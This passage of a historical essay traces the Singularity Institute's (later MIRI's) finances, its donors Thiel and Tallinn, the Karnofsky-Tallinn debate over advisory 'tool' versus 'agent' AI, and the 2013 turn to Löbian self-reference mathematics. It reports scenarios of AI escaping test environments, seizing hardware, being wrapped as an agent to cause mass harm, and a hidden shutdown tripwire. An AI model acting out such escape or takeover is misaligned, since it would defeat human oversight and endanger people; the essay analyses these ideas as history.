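Salaries were the other regular expense. The institute began paying Yudkowsky a salary in 2006, the year after Thiel's first offer, and its total pay to officers jumped that year. The total then fell steadily even as donations rose, because the institute was putting more of its money into programmes. Yudkowsky's base salary rose by 20% in 2008. The return for 2009 lists his pay as $95,000, but he told Reinhart that the payroll company had mistakenly counted his January 2010 pay in 2009.

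Much of the work Yudkowsky was paid for was writing. He wrote a long series of essays on how to think clearly, now known as the Sequences, for Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson had started in November 2006. In February 2009 he used the essays as the starting material for LessWrong, a public forum on the same subjects, and he finished the series that April. Since 2003 he had hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract the programmers he needed.

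The essays therefore helped the institute recruit. It reported that many of its visiting fellows had first discovered it through LessWrong. The visiting fellows programme, which began in 2009, brought graduate students and undergraduates to the institute to write talks and papers. Reinhart reproduces a list of ten papers and talks by the institute's people from that year. Four were talks at its own Summit, and four were papers for conferences on computing and philosophy, including "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions". The other two were an invited talk on forecasting at the Santa Fe Institute and a paper by Peter de Blanc on the mathematics of expected utility.

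This was a respectable year's output for a handful of badly paid people, and much more than the institute had produced before. Most of it was philosophy and forecasting, and only de Blanc's paper looks much like the mathematics that the institute took up in 2013.

The institute may have done more research than the list suggests. A commenter under Reinhart's review who knew the institute well wrote that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff kept their AI work in a separate "box", and that people accused Yudkowsky of being too secretive about it more often than too careless. Donors can't easily judge secret work. Reinhart asked the institute to report periodically on what its research fellows were doing, and wondered how anyone would verify the value of the core research in the years to come.

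The institute also reported losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, nearly a fifth of its receipts for the year and almost as much as Thiel had given in 2007. Amy Willey, who had started as an intern that September, uncovered the theft in November. The institute made her chief compliance officer a month later and chief operating officer the following April. Timelines attributes the theft to "a contractor" in one description and to two former employees in another.

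The same well-informed commenter said that the institute had pressed criminal charges to deter anyone else from trying. Directors could now check the bank accounts online at any time, and they reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. Three of the five directors were major recent donors, so some of the institute's funders now had the legal control that Thiel's role as an advisor never gave him.

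Other readers were less forgiving, and one called it totally embarrassing that an organisation devoted to protecting humanity had failed to protect its own bank account. Reinhart, who had never given to the institute before, thought it spent its money efficiently on the whole and decided to donate.

### What the staff told GiveWell

The fullest account of the budget comes from the staff. In February 2011 Karnofsky asked Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme, and others to go through everything the institute was doing and what it cost. They put total expenses at around $500,000 a year.

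| Item | Cost per year | Share of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, research fellow | $80,000 | 16% |
| Michael Vassar, president | $60,000 | 12% |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | $50,000 | 10% |
| Anna Salamon, research fellow | $36,000 | 7% |
| Fellows programme, at $15,000 a month | $180,000 | 36% |
| Everything else | $94,000 | 19% |

The last row is the total minus the figures the staff gave. The total is probably a little low, since ProPublica's data imply spending of about $640,000 in 2010, though the staff may have left out the Summit because it paid for itself. They said the fellows programme had also nearly paid for itself through the donations it brought in. Most fellows received only room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month.

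The staff described some theoretical work, mainly on the Friendly AI problem of how to build something that can keep modifying its own source code without changing its overall goal. The fellows were trying to model friendliness and to formalise a version of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. They were also thinking about why we see no sign of aliens and what this implies about humanity's chances of colonising the stars.

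The senior people were mostly working on other things. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality. Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic journals, largely for prestige. Vassar wanted to set up a "Persistent Problems Group", in which recognised experts would make sense of the research on popular but confusing topics such as diet. The group might have shown that the institute was good at reasoning, but its work would have had little to do with self-improving systems.

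The staff said they were "still trying to lay the basic groundwork" for building a Friendly AI. Once that was done and the right team was in place, the project might cost several million dollars a year.

Karnofsky accepted several of the staff's most controversial views, including the danger from an unfriendly AI, but he doubted this team could do anything about it. He saw few impressive achievements, and suggested that people with rare insight into AI ought to be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition. The staff answered that the institute had often changed direction. Yudkowsky had dropped the programming language Flare, for instance, once he decided it solved the wrong problem. They also thought publishing anything useful for building AGI could work against their mission by helping others build an unfriendly one first.

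That is a coherent reason for having no results, but an unproductive organisation would give the same reason. Karnofsky said he would wait for results. When he remarked that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute, the staff cited Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. He already knew about Thiel, whose support had evidently not convinced him, and he asked to talk to Tallinn.

Thiel's support was weaker evidence for the institute's approach than the staff supposed. He had praised the people and called the problem important, but he never discussed the institute's research in these interviews and talks, or said that its approach would work.

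Thiel's descriptions fit the spending better than the 2007 appeal did. He had said that he was paying clever people to think about something distant that nobody else would fund. The institute employed such people, on modest salaries, and put on a conference that made the subject more respectable. The appeal had promised a programme to develop safe self-improving systems. Nearly four years later the institute had developed none, had dropped the one AGI project it had helped to start, and was paying a few people to work on the theory. A generous reader can point to the word "long-term", but much of the work was essays, recruitment and events, which would have surprised someone who gave $50 in 2007 for research on safe AI.

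### The DeepMind investment

Thiel also found an investment through the Summit. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed computer games, and Shane Legg, the researcher who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008, wanted to start a company to build AGI. According to accounts given years later, they met Thiel through the August 2010 Summit in San Francisco, and he put $2.25 million into what became DeepMind.

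Thiel's known gifts to the institute up to 2012 total $475,000, and he invested nearly five times as much in DeepMind. That investment would have funded the institute for four and a half years at the spending rate its staff gave Karnofsky. Even his foundation's later total of more than $1.6 million may well be smaller than the DeepMind investment.

The two sums are not quite comparable. An investor gets shares and may get his money back many times over, while a donor gets at most a tax deduction, so people routinely invest more in a company than they would give to a charity. Thiel's 2007 rule of giving money away only where no market would do the job also explains the difference. By 2010 he evidently believed that a company could build AGI and that investors would pay for it, but nobody had a business plan for making AGI safe.

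The rule explains why safety work received donations and AGI development received investment, but the result was still bad for the institute. Its supporters had paid for a conference to warn people about unsafe AI, and the conference had helped finance an attempt to build AGI. In 2008 Legg had told Yudkowsky that the cautious group would be second to build it, and two years later the institute's own patron was funding Legg's early work.

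## How Tallinn came to the institute and why he gave

By the time Thiel invested in DeepMind, the institute had found another rich supporter, one who was mainly worried about the danger. Jaan Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia, trained in physics and ran a video game company for ten years before he worked on Kazaa and Skype. In a May 2012 CV, Tartu Ülikooli Sihtasutus' *Jaan Tallinn* (2012), he described himself as responsible for Skype's overall architecture and for major parts of the code shared by every version. He sold his shares after eBay bought Skype in 2005, and was still working there when he began looking for something else to do.

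### From Yudkowsky's essays to a first gift

According to Popular Science's 2018 profile *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007. Yudkowsky wrote it early on, when he wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible, and predicted in it that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years. Tallinn looked for more of his writing and found over 1,000 articles and posts.

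Many of Yudkowsky's posts were on Overcoming Bias, among Robin Hanson's posts and long comment threads. In Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, a podcast interview from April 2026, Tallinn described the program he wrote to make Yudkowsky's posts readable. It put them in date order, noted which of Yudkowsky's cryptic links were worth following, and cut off each comment thread after his last reply. Tallinn said he eventually decided that Yudkowsky could write faster than he could read, and emailed him.

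The dates don't quite agree. Tallinn now thinks he found the essays in 2008, or perhaps 2007. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* in April 2023 that he had met Yudkowsky almost exactly 14 years earlier, which would be the spring of 2009. If, as Popular Science reports, he read for most of a year and wrote as soon as he had finished, he probably started in 2008.

Tallinn wrote the email all in lowercase, as he usually does. He introduced himself as one of Skype's founding engineers and agreed that preparing for AI to surpass people was one of humanity's top tasks. He soon flew to the Bay Area for other meetings and talked with Yudkowsky for four hours at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae. Yudkowsky remembers him as one of the rare people who understood both the ideas and the details. Tallinn recalls that he looked for flaws in the arguments and found none.

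Afterwards he wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000. If this was in 2009, it was less than 1% of what the institute took in that year. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his name had mattered more than his money, because some people would listen to these arguments only from someone with a reputation. He began giving talks on the subject, including one to a group of entrepreneurs in Finland.

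In February 2011 the institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had also spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas, and had become a donor after failing to find one. The staff were talking to a charity evaluator they wanted to impress, and they didn't say whom Tallinn had asked. The search has some value, since few donors look for reasons not to give. But people who have never thought about an argument are unlikely to have a good answer to it, and Tallinn later said that most of the AI developers he met were unaware of the problem. Karnofsky told the staff that he too had seen few decisive answers to their arguments, but that this could be because the best-qualified people were ignoring them.

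### The challenge with Edwin Evans

The drive that Tallinn backed with Edwin Evans ran from 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011. MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) describes Evans as the head of Quinly, a startup that made mobile apps, and Tallinn as the more recent donor of the two. It does not say how much of the $125,000 match each man contributed. If other donors gave enough to use the whole match, the drive would raise $250,000, about half of what the staff said the institute spent in a year.

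In the appeal, the institute told donors that its resident researchers had increased from three to four, its people had given over a dozen presentations in 2010, and Yudkowsky's book on rationality had reached a first draft. Tallinn's own statement instead argued that humans became the dominant species by being the most intelligent one, and that "This century we are going to cede that crown to machines." After that the machines would steer history, and people would have only one chance to get the transition right. He had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously, so he thought it worth following this one "across 10 time zones".

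That argument supports working on the problem, and choosing the institute because it had so little competition, but it isn't evidence that the institute was doing the work well.

Evans also helped to fund a later match, and MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) lists him among its eight donors, without Tallinn. But Tallinn kept giving, and by 2018 Popular Science put his gifts since the first cheque at more than $600,000.

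### What he told Karnofsky

Karnofsky spoke with Tallinn by phone on 10 May 2011. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn then argued by email until 24 June and agreed to publish the exchange.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) both edited the notes of the call, so the recorded answers are tidier than what they said at the time. Karnofsky noticed, for instance, that Tallinn had dropped a remark about the importance of preventing a hard takeoff. Tallinn replied that he had been trying to be more precise, and offered a clearer wording. The emails are less polished, and in them the two men seem much more to be thinking aloud.

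Karnofsky first asked whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little about its research. He thought its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem, and it was the first group to bring it to his attention. He also valued the Singularity Summit as a place to spread these ideas.

He wanted tools next. One example he gave was a "tripwire", a mechanism hidden from an AGI that would shut it down if its behaviour strayed from what its makers expected. He knew the institute was working on another, a decision theory that a machine would still endorse after rewriting its own code. When Karnofsky asked whether he would rather see the institute raise awareness or develop tools, he said tools were clearly more valuable.

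A reader of the LessWrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* suggested that identifying the problem might be 99% of the institute's value. The institute had already done that by 2011, so further donations had to be for something else. Tallinn was paying for the tools, which the institute had not yet produced.

He also said the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing, which agrees with what the staff had told Karnofsky in February. He wanted them to think about how they could widen the search for answers if they had more.

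Karnofsky compared building safety tools in 2011 to designing Facebook before anyone was using the internet. Tallinn answered that he wasn't treating the work as an ordinary technology project meant to help the economy. He put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, and compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where a patient tries to find a cure even if the timing is bad because doing nothing is worse.

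Tallinn also gave a double-digit probability to a hard takeoff this century, and at least 10% to AGI within two decades (by about 2031). Karnofsky called the second estimate reasonable, so they were not really arguing about dates. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who later founded the research centre CSER with Tallinn, recalls on its website that they once shared a taxi in Copenhagen, probably that same summer. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Each of those diseases kills very roughly one person in five in rich countries, so the comparison fits what he had told Karnofsky.

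None of these figures is the probability that a donation would help. Some people had argued to Karnofsky that so much was at stake that even a minute chance of success would justify supporting the institute. He called this "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify paying. The institute's staff rejected the argument too. Tallinn thought the chance of disaster was far from minute, but a 20% chance of disaster is compatible with a one-in-a-million chance that a particular charity prevents it, and he didn't estimate the chance that the institute would.

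Tallinn went only as far as vouching for the team. He said he had been programming for most of his life and could tell from talking to them that they were very intelligent and deeply familiar with the problems. Karnofsky wanted something an outsider could check, and again suggested that the institute produce useful software along the way. Tallinn said this was like demanding that a cure for a fatal disease also have some other use. That is a fair reply if the software is meant to make money, but Karnofsky mainly wanted it as a test of whether the researchers were any good.

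Thiel and Tallinn both thought highly of the people at the institute, and neither claimed to have studied its research closely. Their reasons for giving were different. Thiel paid for projects that markets neglected. He feared that the Singularity would come too late, and had wanted well-meaning people to hurry. Tallinn feared that it would kill him, and thought that even well-meaning people could destroy the world with a bug. He warned Karnofsky against treating the past benefits of technology as an excuse for waiting. They also disagreed about recruiting other donors. In Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, a 2020 interview, Tallinn recalled showing Thiel an early list of things he might do, with persuading other wealthy people near the top. As he remembered it, Thiel told him that talking to them was pointless. Tallinn tried anyway. He guessed that he had approached about a thousand billionaires,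 and said he had very little to show for it.

### An AGI that works like Google Maps

Karnofsky doubted that anything the institute worked out in 2011 would still matter by the time someone built an AGI.

He expected that, for a long time, people working with computers would outdo computers alone in every field, including the study of intelligence. A team with good enough narrow AI (AI that is very capable in one area) could then quickly redo all of the institute's work and go well beyond it. He imagined a "philosopher AI" that did philosophy at a superhuman level and nothing else. Such a team might instead use its tools to take over the world, which would also make the institute's work moot. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that one of these things would happen before AGI.

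If AGI came first, he expected it to resemble Google Maps. The driver names a destination, the program suggests a route and shows what it would look like, and the driver can ask for a different one. The program never touches the steering wheel. Karnofsky wrote this out as a few lines of code, which amount to four steps:

1. Turn the user's request into a function *U* that scores outcomes.
2. For each possible action *a*, use a fixed set of data *D* to predict the outcome, *P*(*a*, *D*).
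3. Calculate the score of that outcome, *U*(*P*(*a*, *D*)).
4. Report the action with the highest score, along with its likely consequences, and stop.

Only the prediction function *P* would need to go well beyond what people and computers could already do. Karnofsky thought programmers would probably build it by working out how humans make predictions and running the same method on better hardware with more data. Computers had overtaken people at arithmetic in much the same way, without needing to rewrite their own code.

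Tallinn thought all the difficulties were hidden in *P*. He asked what the machine would do with an extremely hard question, such as whether a given program will ever halt. It would have powerful parts working towards an answer, and it might understand physics better than its makers. He asked what would stop it from taking over more hardware, or damaging something else, to finish the calculation. Karnofsky replied that a prediction is only a calculation, and that people work out the consequences of actions all the time without taking them.

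Tallinn also argued that an adviser is easy to turn into an agent. Somebody could write a short "master" program that queries the adviser for the best action, carries it out and repeats. In his example, the program keeps querying the adviser for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that such a program would probably be powerful, but thought that no reasonable person would be tempted to run one and that a greedy owner would just ask the adviser for superweapons.

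Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that the machine would be very dangerous in the wrong hands, but disagreed about whether the institute could do anything about it. Karnofsky thought a malicious owner would ignore research on friendliness and a well-meaning one wouldn't need it. Tallinn thought the institute's work would make it more likely that the developers would care about safety and that someone would build a Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one.

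They also argued about whether the machine could improve itself. Karnofsky pointed out that evolution had taken millions of years of trial and error to develop the human method of prediction, so even a very intelligent machine might be unable to improve on it quickly. Tallinn answered that human intelligence is a recent product of evolution and probably far from the best possible. Evolution had to build it from unsuitable materials, and selected for the survival of genes rather than clear thinking. He expected developers to put an early AGI to work on its own code, because software teams are always short of good programmers.

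One LessWrong reader argued that a program can be an agent even if all it does is print text. If it predicts the consequences of giving each possible answer and then picks the answer with the best consequences, it is choosing its words for their effect on the world. Karnofsky's code scored the actions a user might take, not the answers the program might give, so whether the objection applies depends on how someone builds the program. Still, having a program "just report the best plan" is a less complete safety measure than it sounds.

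### "Too many ANDs"

On 24 June Tallinn tried to reduce Karnofsky's position to a single claim. He wrote that Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that, barring some other catastrophe, the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, *and* that it would have no harmful side effects, *and* that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10% based on the "too many ANDs" heuristic alone, and probably below 1% after considering other evidence.

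The heuristic comes from a basic rule of probability. The chance that several things are all true is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first is true, and so on. The result can't be higher than the least likely of them, and it is usually a good deal lower. With invented numbers:

| Condition | Doubtful | Confident | Needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first AGI only predicts and advises | 60% | 90% | 99.7% |
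| If so, it has no harmful side effects | 50% | 90% | 99.7% |
| If both, nobody uses it to make another kind of AGI | 30% | 90% | 99.7% |
| All three | 9% | 73% | 99% |

The last column supports Tallinn's argument. To be 99% sure of the whole claim, Karnofsky would have to be nearly certain of each part, which is hard to justify for a machine that nobody has built. But the middle column shows that the number of ANDs alone is not enough to bring the claim's probability below 10%. With three conditions, each would need a probability of less than about 46% on average. Karnofsky had a reason to set them much higher, since nearly all software to date had worked as an adviser to people. If that reason is good, it supports all three conditions at once.

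Tallinn's summary also left out the scenario that Karnofsky thought most likely. Karnofsky replied that the summary wasn't exactly his position, though it might be close enough for the time being, and repeated that he mainly expected narrow AI to overtake the institute's work. His argument therefore has an OR as well as the ANDs, because either scenario would make the institute's work moot. If there is a 60% chance that narrow AI overtakes the work, and a 9% chance of the Google Maps scenario in the remaining cases, the probability that the work is moot is about 64%. If the chance of the Google Maps scenario is 73% instead, that probability is about 89%.

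Even 89% leaves one chance in nine that the work would matter. Someone who sees the situation as a terminal disease would probably pay for that chance. Karnofsky, who had other charities to compare the institute with, would still ask whether this team could do anything useful with it. He concluded that he and Tallinn differed mostly on philosophical questions, such as how to act on low probabilities, and on how people would use the technology. Tallinn thought instead that they had found one concrete disagreement, about how likely the Google Maps scenario was, and that this was enough to explain why they valued the institute so differently.

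In 2012 Karnofsky published a critique of the institute that developed his side of the argument. Later events have fit Tallinn's view of how people would use AI better than Karnofsky's. Karnofsky had expected developers to let a machine act on its own only once they were very confident that it was safe. In 2026 Tallinn told Manifold that AI companies were in a cut-throat race and were using coding agents to help build the next generation of models. He also said that existing AIs had already got out of several test environments.

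But neither man had foreseen how developers would build these systems. Karnofsky had thought that a machine could learn general intelligence by trial and error only in a perfect simulation of the world, so people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Tallinn had expected a program that improved its own code. The models that made AI a public concern learned from enormous amounts of data, and their makers still don't understand them well.

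### Amodei's doubt

Amodei said little on the call, but his objection was more basic than Karnofsky's. He first wondered whether all the AI research at companies such as Google and Facebook would change people's ideas of what an intelligent system is and make the institute's work irrelevant. Tallinn thought neuroscientists and AGI startups were more likely to do that than big companies, with the possible exception of Google. He added that the stakes were too high to rely on that happening, and that he felt as though they were trying to defuse a bomb.

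Amodei questioned the comparison. He thought the ideas of "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" were so vague that the most likely outcome was that neither would apply to what actually happened. In his words, "there may or may not be a bomb". If there was one, it might look nothing like what they expected, and the actions they thought would defuse it might be the most likely to set it off.

Tallinn replied that intelligence is obviously explosive, since humans had disrupted the whole planet with it in the last 100,000 years. He found it hard to imagine that machines as far above us as we are above insects would leave the world much as it was. He said the burden of proof was therefore on people who claimed the institute's work could not be useful.

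This answers only half of the objection. Human history is decent evidence that a much more intelligent machine would be dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that anyone in 2011 knew which research would reduce the danger. Amodei had suggested that some of that research might do harm.

### How his views have changed

Tallinn still makes the argument that first persuaded him. In 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that humans, rather than chimpanzees, decide the future because humans are more intelligent, and that people were working furiously to give up that advantage. In 2026 he said he had never seen Yudkowsky be completely off base about anything, and that this was unfortunate.

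He has become less sure of how things would go wrong. By 2018 he was saying publicly that he missed having one clear idea of the danger. He still thought that a self-improving AI could escape control in a laboratory, but he had come to think that machines might also surpass people without understanding their own workings, and cause slower, messier trouble. In 2026 he sketched a future in which companies replace their staff with AI one job at a time, until the economy serves machines and people have little part in it. He called this particular story unlikely because it has too many steps, the same rule he had used against Karnofsky.

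In 2020 Tallinn told Manifold which two arguments against worrying about AI he would be least surprised to see turn out true. One was that AI could solve so many other problems that the risk was worth taking. The other, which he called crazy, was that keeping humans around might take so few resources that a superintelligence with the rest of the universe to use would leave them alone. In the same interview he gave a limited defence of provably safe AI. He thought it might be possible to prove that a tightly constrained system would never do certain things, but that is much less than proving an unrestricted AGI good for humanity.

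As AI improved, he began to attach his estimates to particular systems. In 2023 he put the risk of a disaster that ends all life at between 1% and 50% each time developers used ten times as much computing power to train a model. He took 7% as a middle value and expected five or six more such steps, after which, he said, we would more likely be dead than not. His arithmetic doesn't support this, because a 7% risk at each of six steps leaves about a 65% chance of survival. Even odds would require a risk of about 11% a step, which is still well inside his range.

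By April 2026 he expected AGI in "years, not decades", though he stressed how uncertain he was. He preferred not to give an overall probability of disaster, in case the estimate became self-fulfilling, but guessed it would be about 80% if he stopped working on the problem.

Tallinn's view of what money can do has changed the most. In 2011 he wanted tools more than awareness. In 2026 he told Manifold that much of the technical work done by people worried about safety had helped make AI more capable. He said a donor could be fairly sure of having an effect, but much less sure whether it would be good or bad, because "sign uncertainties are everywhere". Amodei had warned him of something similar on the phone 15 years earlier. Tallinn was now putting more of his effort into public awareness, hoping voters would demand rules for AI companies.

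## Why the institute turned to mathematics in 2013

The Singularity Institute began to change when it got a new director. Within two years of Tallinn's exchange with Karnofsky, it had sold its conference, changed its name and moved most of its effort into mathematics.

### Luke Muehlhauser takes over

The institute hired Luke Muehlhauser as a research fellow in September 2011 and made him executive director in November, though he had never managed anything. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique by Karnofsky, he said he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts said, asking people who had already solved it, and following their advice. When he phoned the institute's advisors, a group Thiel had joined in 2006, most told him nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice.

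Yudkowsky wrote in the same thread that he had never been able to run the institute, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not managed to either. By his account, it lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because it had enough money anyway. If so, the donations of the 2000s mostly kept it open until then.

### Karnofsky's critique

On 11 May, Karnofsky (2012) explained to readers of LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He thought it had several traits of an ineffective organisation, and that an AI catastrophe would be more likely if people accepted its arguments. He also suggested that donors would probably do more for its mission by withholding their money, given how much it already had.

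Karnofsky doubted that any theory could make a Friendly AI safe enough to switch on. He imagined that the institute had built an AGI, had a formal argument that its goals were good, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check it. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers often prove that a scheme is secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". The designers of an AGI might also choose values that turn out to be terrible, or give the machine a flawed picture of the world that causes trouble only after it has started changing things. Karnofsky called this "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", with no experiment beforehand.

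The rest of his technical case developed the Google Maps argument he had made to Tallinn. He now called a program that only displays the best action a "tool", and one that carries it out an "agent". He thought a tool could even help improve itself, provided the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool. It bothered him that the institute had published almost nothing on why an AGI could not work this way.

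Yudkowsky replied in the comments that calling a program a tool does not make its mathematics easier to get right, and that a badly designed tool would go wrong in much the same way as a badly designed agent. A reader who worked as a system administrator made the more practical objection that they routinely wrote programs to answer a question and, once the programs proved reliable, let them act with as little human input as possible. On this account, people turn tools into agents to save work, and need not be greedy or reckless to do so.

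Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, said Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this answer in the institute's favour.

Karnofsky's critique had not asked the institute to turn to mathematics. If he was right, most work on the theory of Friendly AI was pointless until someone had a tool to help with it. But he had been asking since 2011 for achievements that an outsider could check, and a theorem is one of the few things a small unknown group can produce that experts will accept without trusting the group. One reader of the critique similarly suggested that the institute try to prove that a sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, and submit the proof to mathematicians. Yudkowsky said he did not believe the two were indistinguishable.

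### The workshop, the sale and the new name

In November 2012 Yudkowsky spent a week working on mathematics at the institute's headquarters in Berkeley with Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. According to MIRI's December newsletter, the institute mainly wanted to learn how large such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. It saw only a small chance of a significant result in a week, but the participants got one, which they estimated was worth between one and three papers.

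On 6 December, Singularity University (2012), a California organisation that teaches executives and entrepreneurs about new technology, announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. It also bought the Singularity Institute's brand and web domain. Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the money from the sale would help the institute expand its technical research, and that the institute was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

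The institute put most of the proceeds from the Summit's sale into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". Neither the buyer's announcement nor the newsletter gives the price. Thiel had helped to found the Summit, but he had never publicly mentioned the kind of research this fund would support.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a new and separate organisation, took over the institute's classes on clear thinking. Muehlhauser told supporters that 12 years of building a movement had attracted enough people for the institute to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them. His slogan was "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research."

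The sale also required the institute to change its name, so that people would not confuse it with Singularity University. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January. During the institute's market research, researchers had said that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or partisan, and had warned that an organisation's activities can change. The institute therefore wanted a very general name, like those of most university departments. It liked that "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" did not describe its work in detail.

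### The strategy of April 2013

The staff spent dozens of hours on planning between January and March and consulted more than 20 outside advisors. On 13 April, MIRI (2013) published the resulting plan. The institute would do much less public outreach, because more outreach might add little and because the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge were taking it on. MIRI could not match the prestige of either university.

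That left the choice of what to research.

| Kind of research | What it involves | MIRI's decision for 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Expository | Explaining existing ideas clearly | Little, since a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and a survey article would soon cover much of it |
| Strategic | Working out how AI will develop and what would reduce the danger | A minority of the budget, because few people can do it well and academics often reject its assumptions |
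| Philosophy of Friendly AI | Questions that nobody can yet state exactly, such as how to extrapolate human values | A lower priority, for similar reasons |
| Mathematics of Friendly AI | Problems exact enough for a mathematician to start on | The main priority |

MIRI argued that mathematicians can work on an exact problem whether or not they think it matters to the world. It had some evidence for this, because Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and several other professional mathematicians read and commented on a draft of the workshop result within hours of its posting. Commenting involves much less than collaborating, but the institute had spent years trying to get academics' attention.

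Mathematics was also cheap to try. A small workshop cost about $5,000, the same amount as Tallinn's first cheque. MIRI preferred to run several, with different people and formats, before committing to salaries, and it warned that it might not hire any mathematicians that year.

The months of planning settled how much the institute would do besides mathematics, which is less than this account suggests. In December, before the planning began, the Singularity Institute's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) told donors that the institute would prepare for a Friendly AI team and try hard to recruit mathematical talent. By then the institute had also sold the conference and run the first workshop.

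### Why a machine can't vouch for its successor

The new research was about how a machine can rewrite its own code and keep its goals. Testing each new version is not enough when there are many versions. If every rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the machine's goals, the chance that they survive 1,000 rewrites is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Yudkowsky wanted each step from one version to the next to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, so that these small risks would not add up.

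The trouble comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, that can do a reasonable amount of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel had shown that proofs can be encoded as numbers, so such a system can make statements about its own proofs. Löb proved that if the system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P, where "provable" means provable in that same system.

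Löb's theorem implies that a sound system cannot prove "if P is provable, then P" for every statement P, even though this only means that its proofs can be relied on. A system that could prove it for "0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, "If L is provable, then P." Suppose the system can prove "if P is provable, then P."

1. If the system had a proof of L, it could also check that proof, and so prove that L is provable. Together with L itself, this would give it a proof of P.
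2. The system can follow the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable."
3. Combining this with the assumption, it proves "if L is provable, then P."
4. That is exactly what L says, so the system has now proved L.
5. It can check this proof too, which shows that L is provable. By step 3, P follows.

Suppose a machine runs a power station and acts only after proving, in some formal system, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to replace itself with a faster version that follows the same rule and uses the same system.

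1. The machine can't go through everything the new version will ever do, because the new version will have ideas that the old one could not have had. It has to approve the new version in general.
2. It can prove that the new version will take an action only if the system proves that the action is safe.
3. To conclude that whatever the new version does will be safe, it also has to prove, for every possible action, "if the system proves that this action is safe, then it is safe."
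4. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this for every action could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.
5. So if the system is any good, the machine cannot prove what it needs, and it must reject the new version.

The new version may be safe, but the old machine can't approve it, because the new version relies on the same kind of proof that the old one uses, and the old machine can't show that this kind of proof is reliable. For the same reason, it couldn't approve an exact copy of itself. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

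A partial solution is for the machine to use a stronger system, with an extra axiom that everything a certain weaker system proves is true. It could then approve a successor that uses the weaker system. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, so the AI would lose mathematical strength with each rewrite, when it is supposed to become more capable. If the machine starts with a finite number of such systems, it eventually reaches a version that cannot approve a successor.

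### What the first workshop proved

Participants in the November 2012 workshop approached the problem through probability. They started from another theorem about self-reference, which Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s. Tarski showed that a language rich enough for arithmetic cannot contain its own definition of truth. If it could, it would also contain the sentence "this sentence is not true", which is true if it is false and false if it is true.

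The participants replaced truth with degrees of belief. Their system gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about the system's own probabilities. This creates a new paradox if the system gives 100% to every true sentence about its own probabilities and 0% to every false one. No probability is then consistent for the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If the system gives it less than 50%, the sentence is true and should get 100%. If the system gives it 50% or more, the sentence is false and should get 0%.

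Now suppose that the system knows its own probabilities only approximately, though to within any margin you like. It can then give the sentence exactly 50%. It is certain that the figure lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, and also between 49.999% and 50.001%, but it never knows whether the figure is below 50%. Even odds are therefore a reasonable answer, and the contradiction disappears. In symbols, for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

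If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

Christiano had come to Berkeley with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that certain processes leave at least one thing unchanged. Here the theorem guarantees that at least one assignment of probabilities is consistent with the probabilities it gives to statements about itself. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

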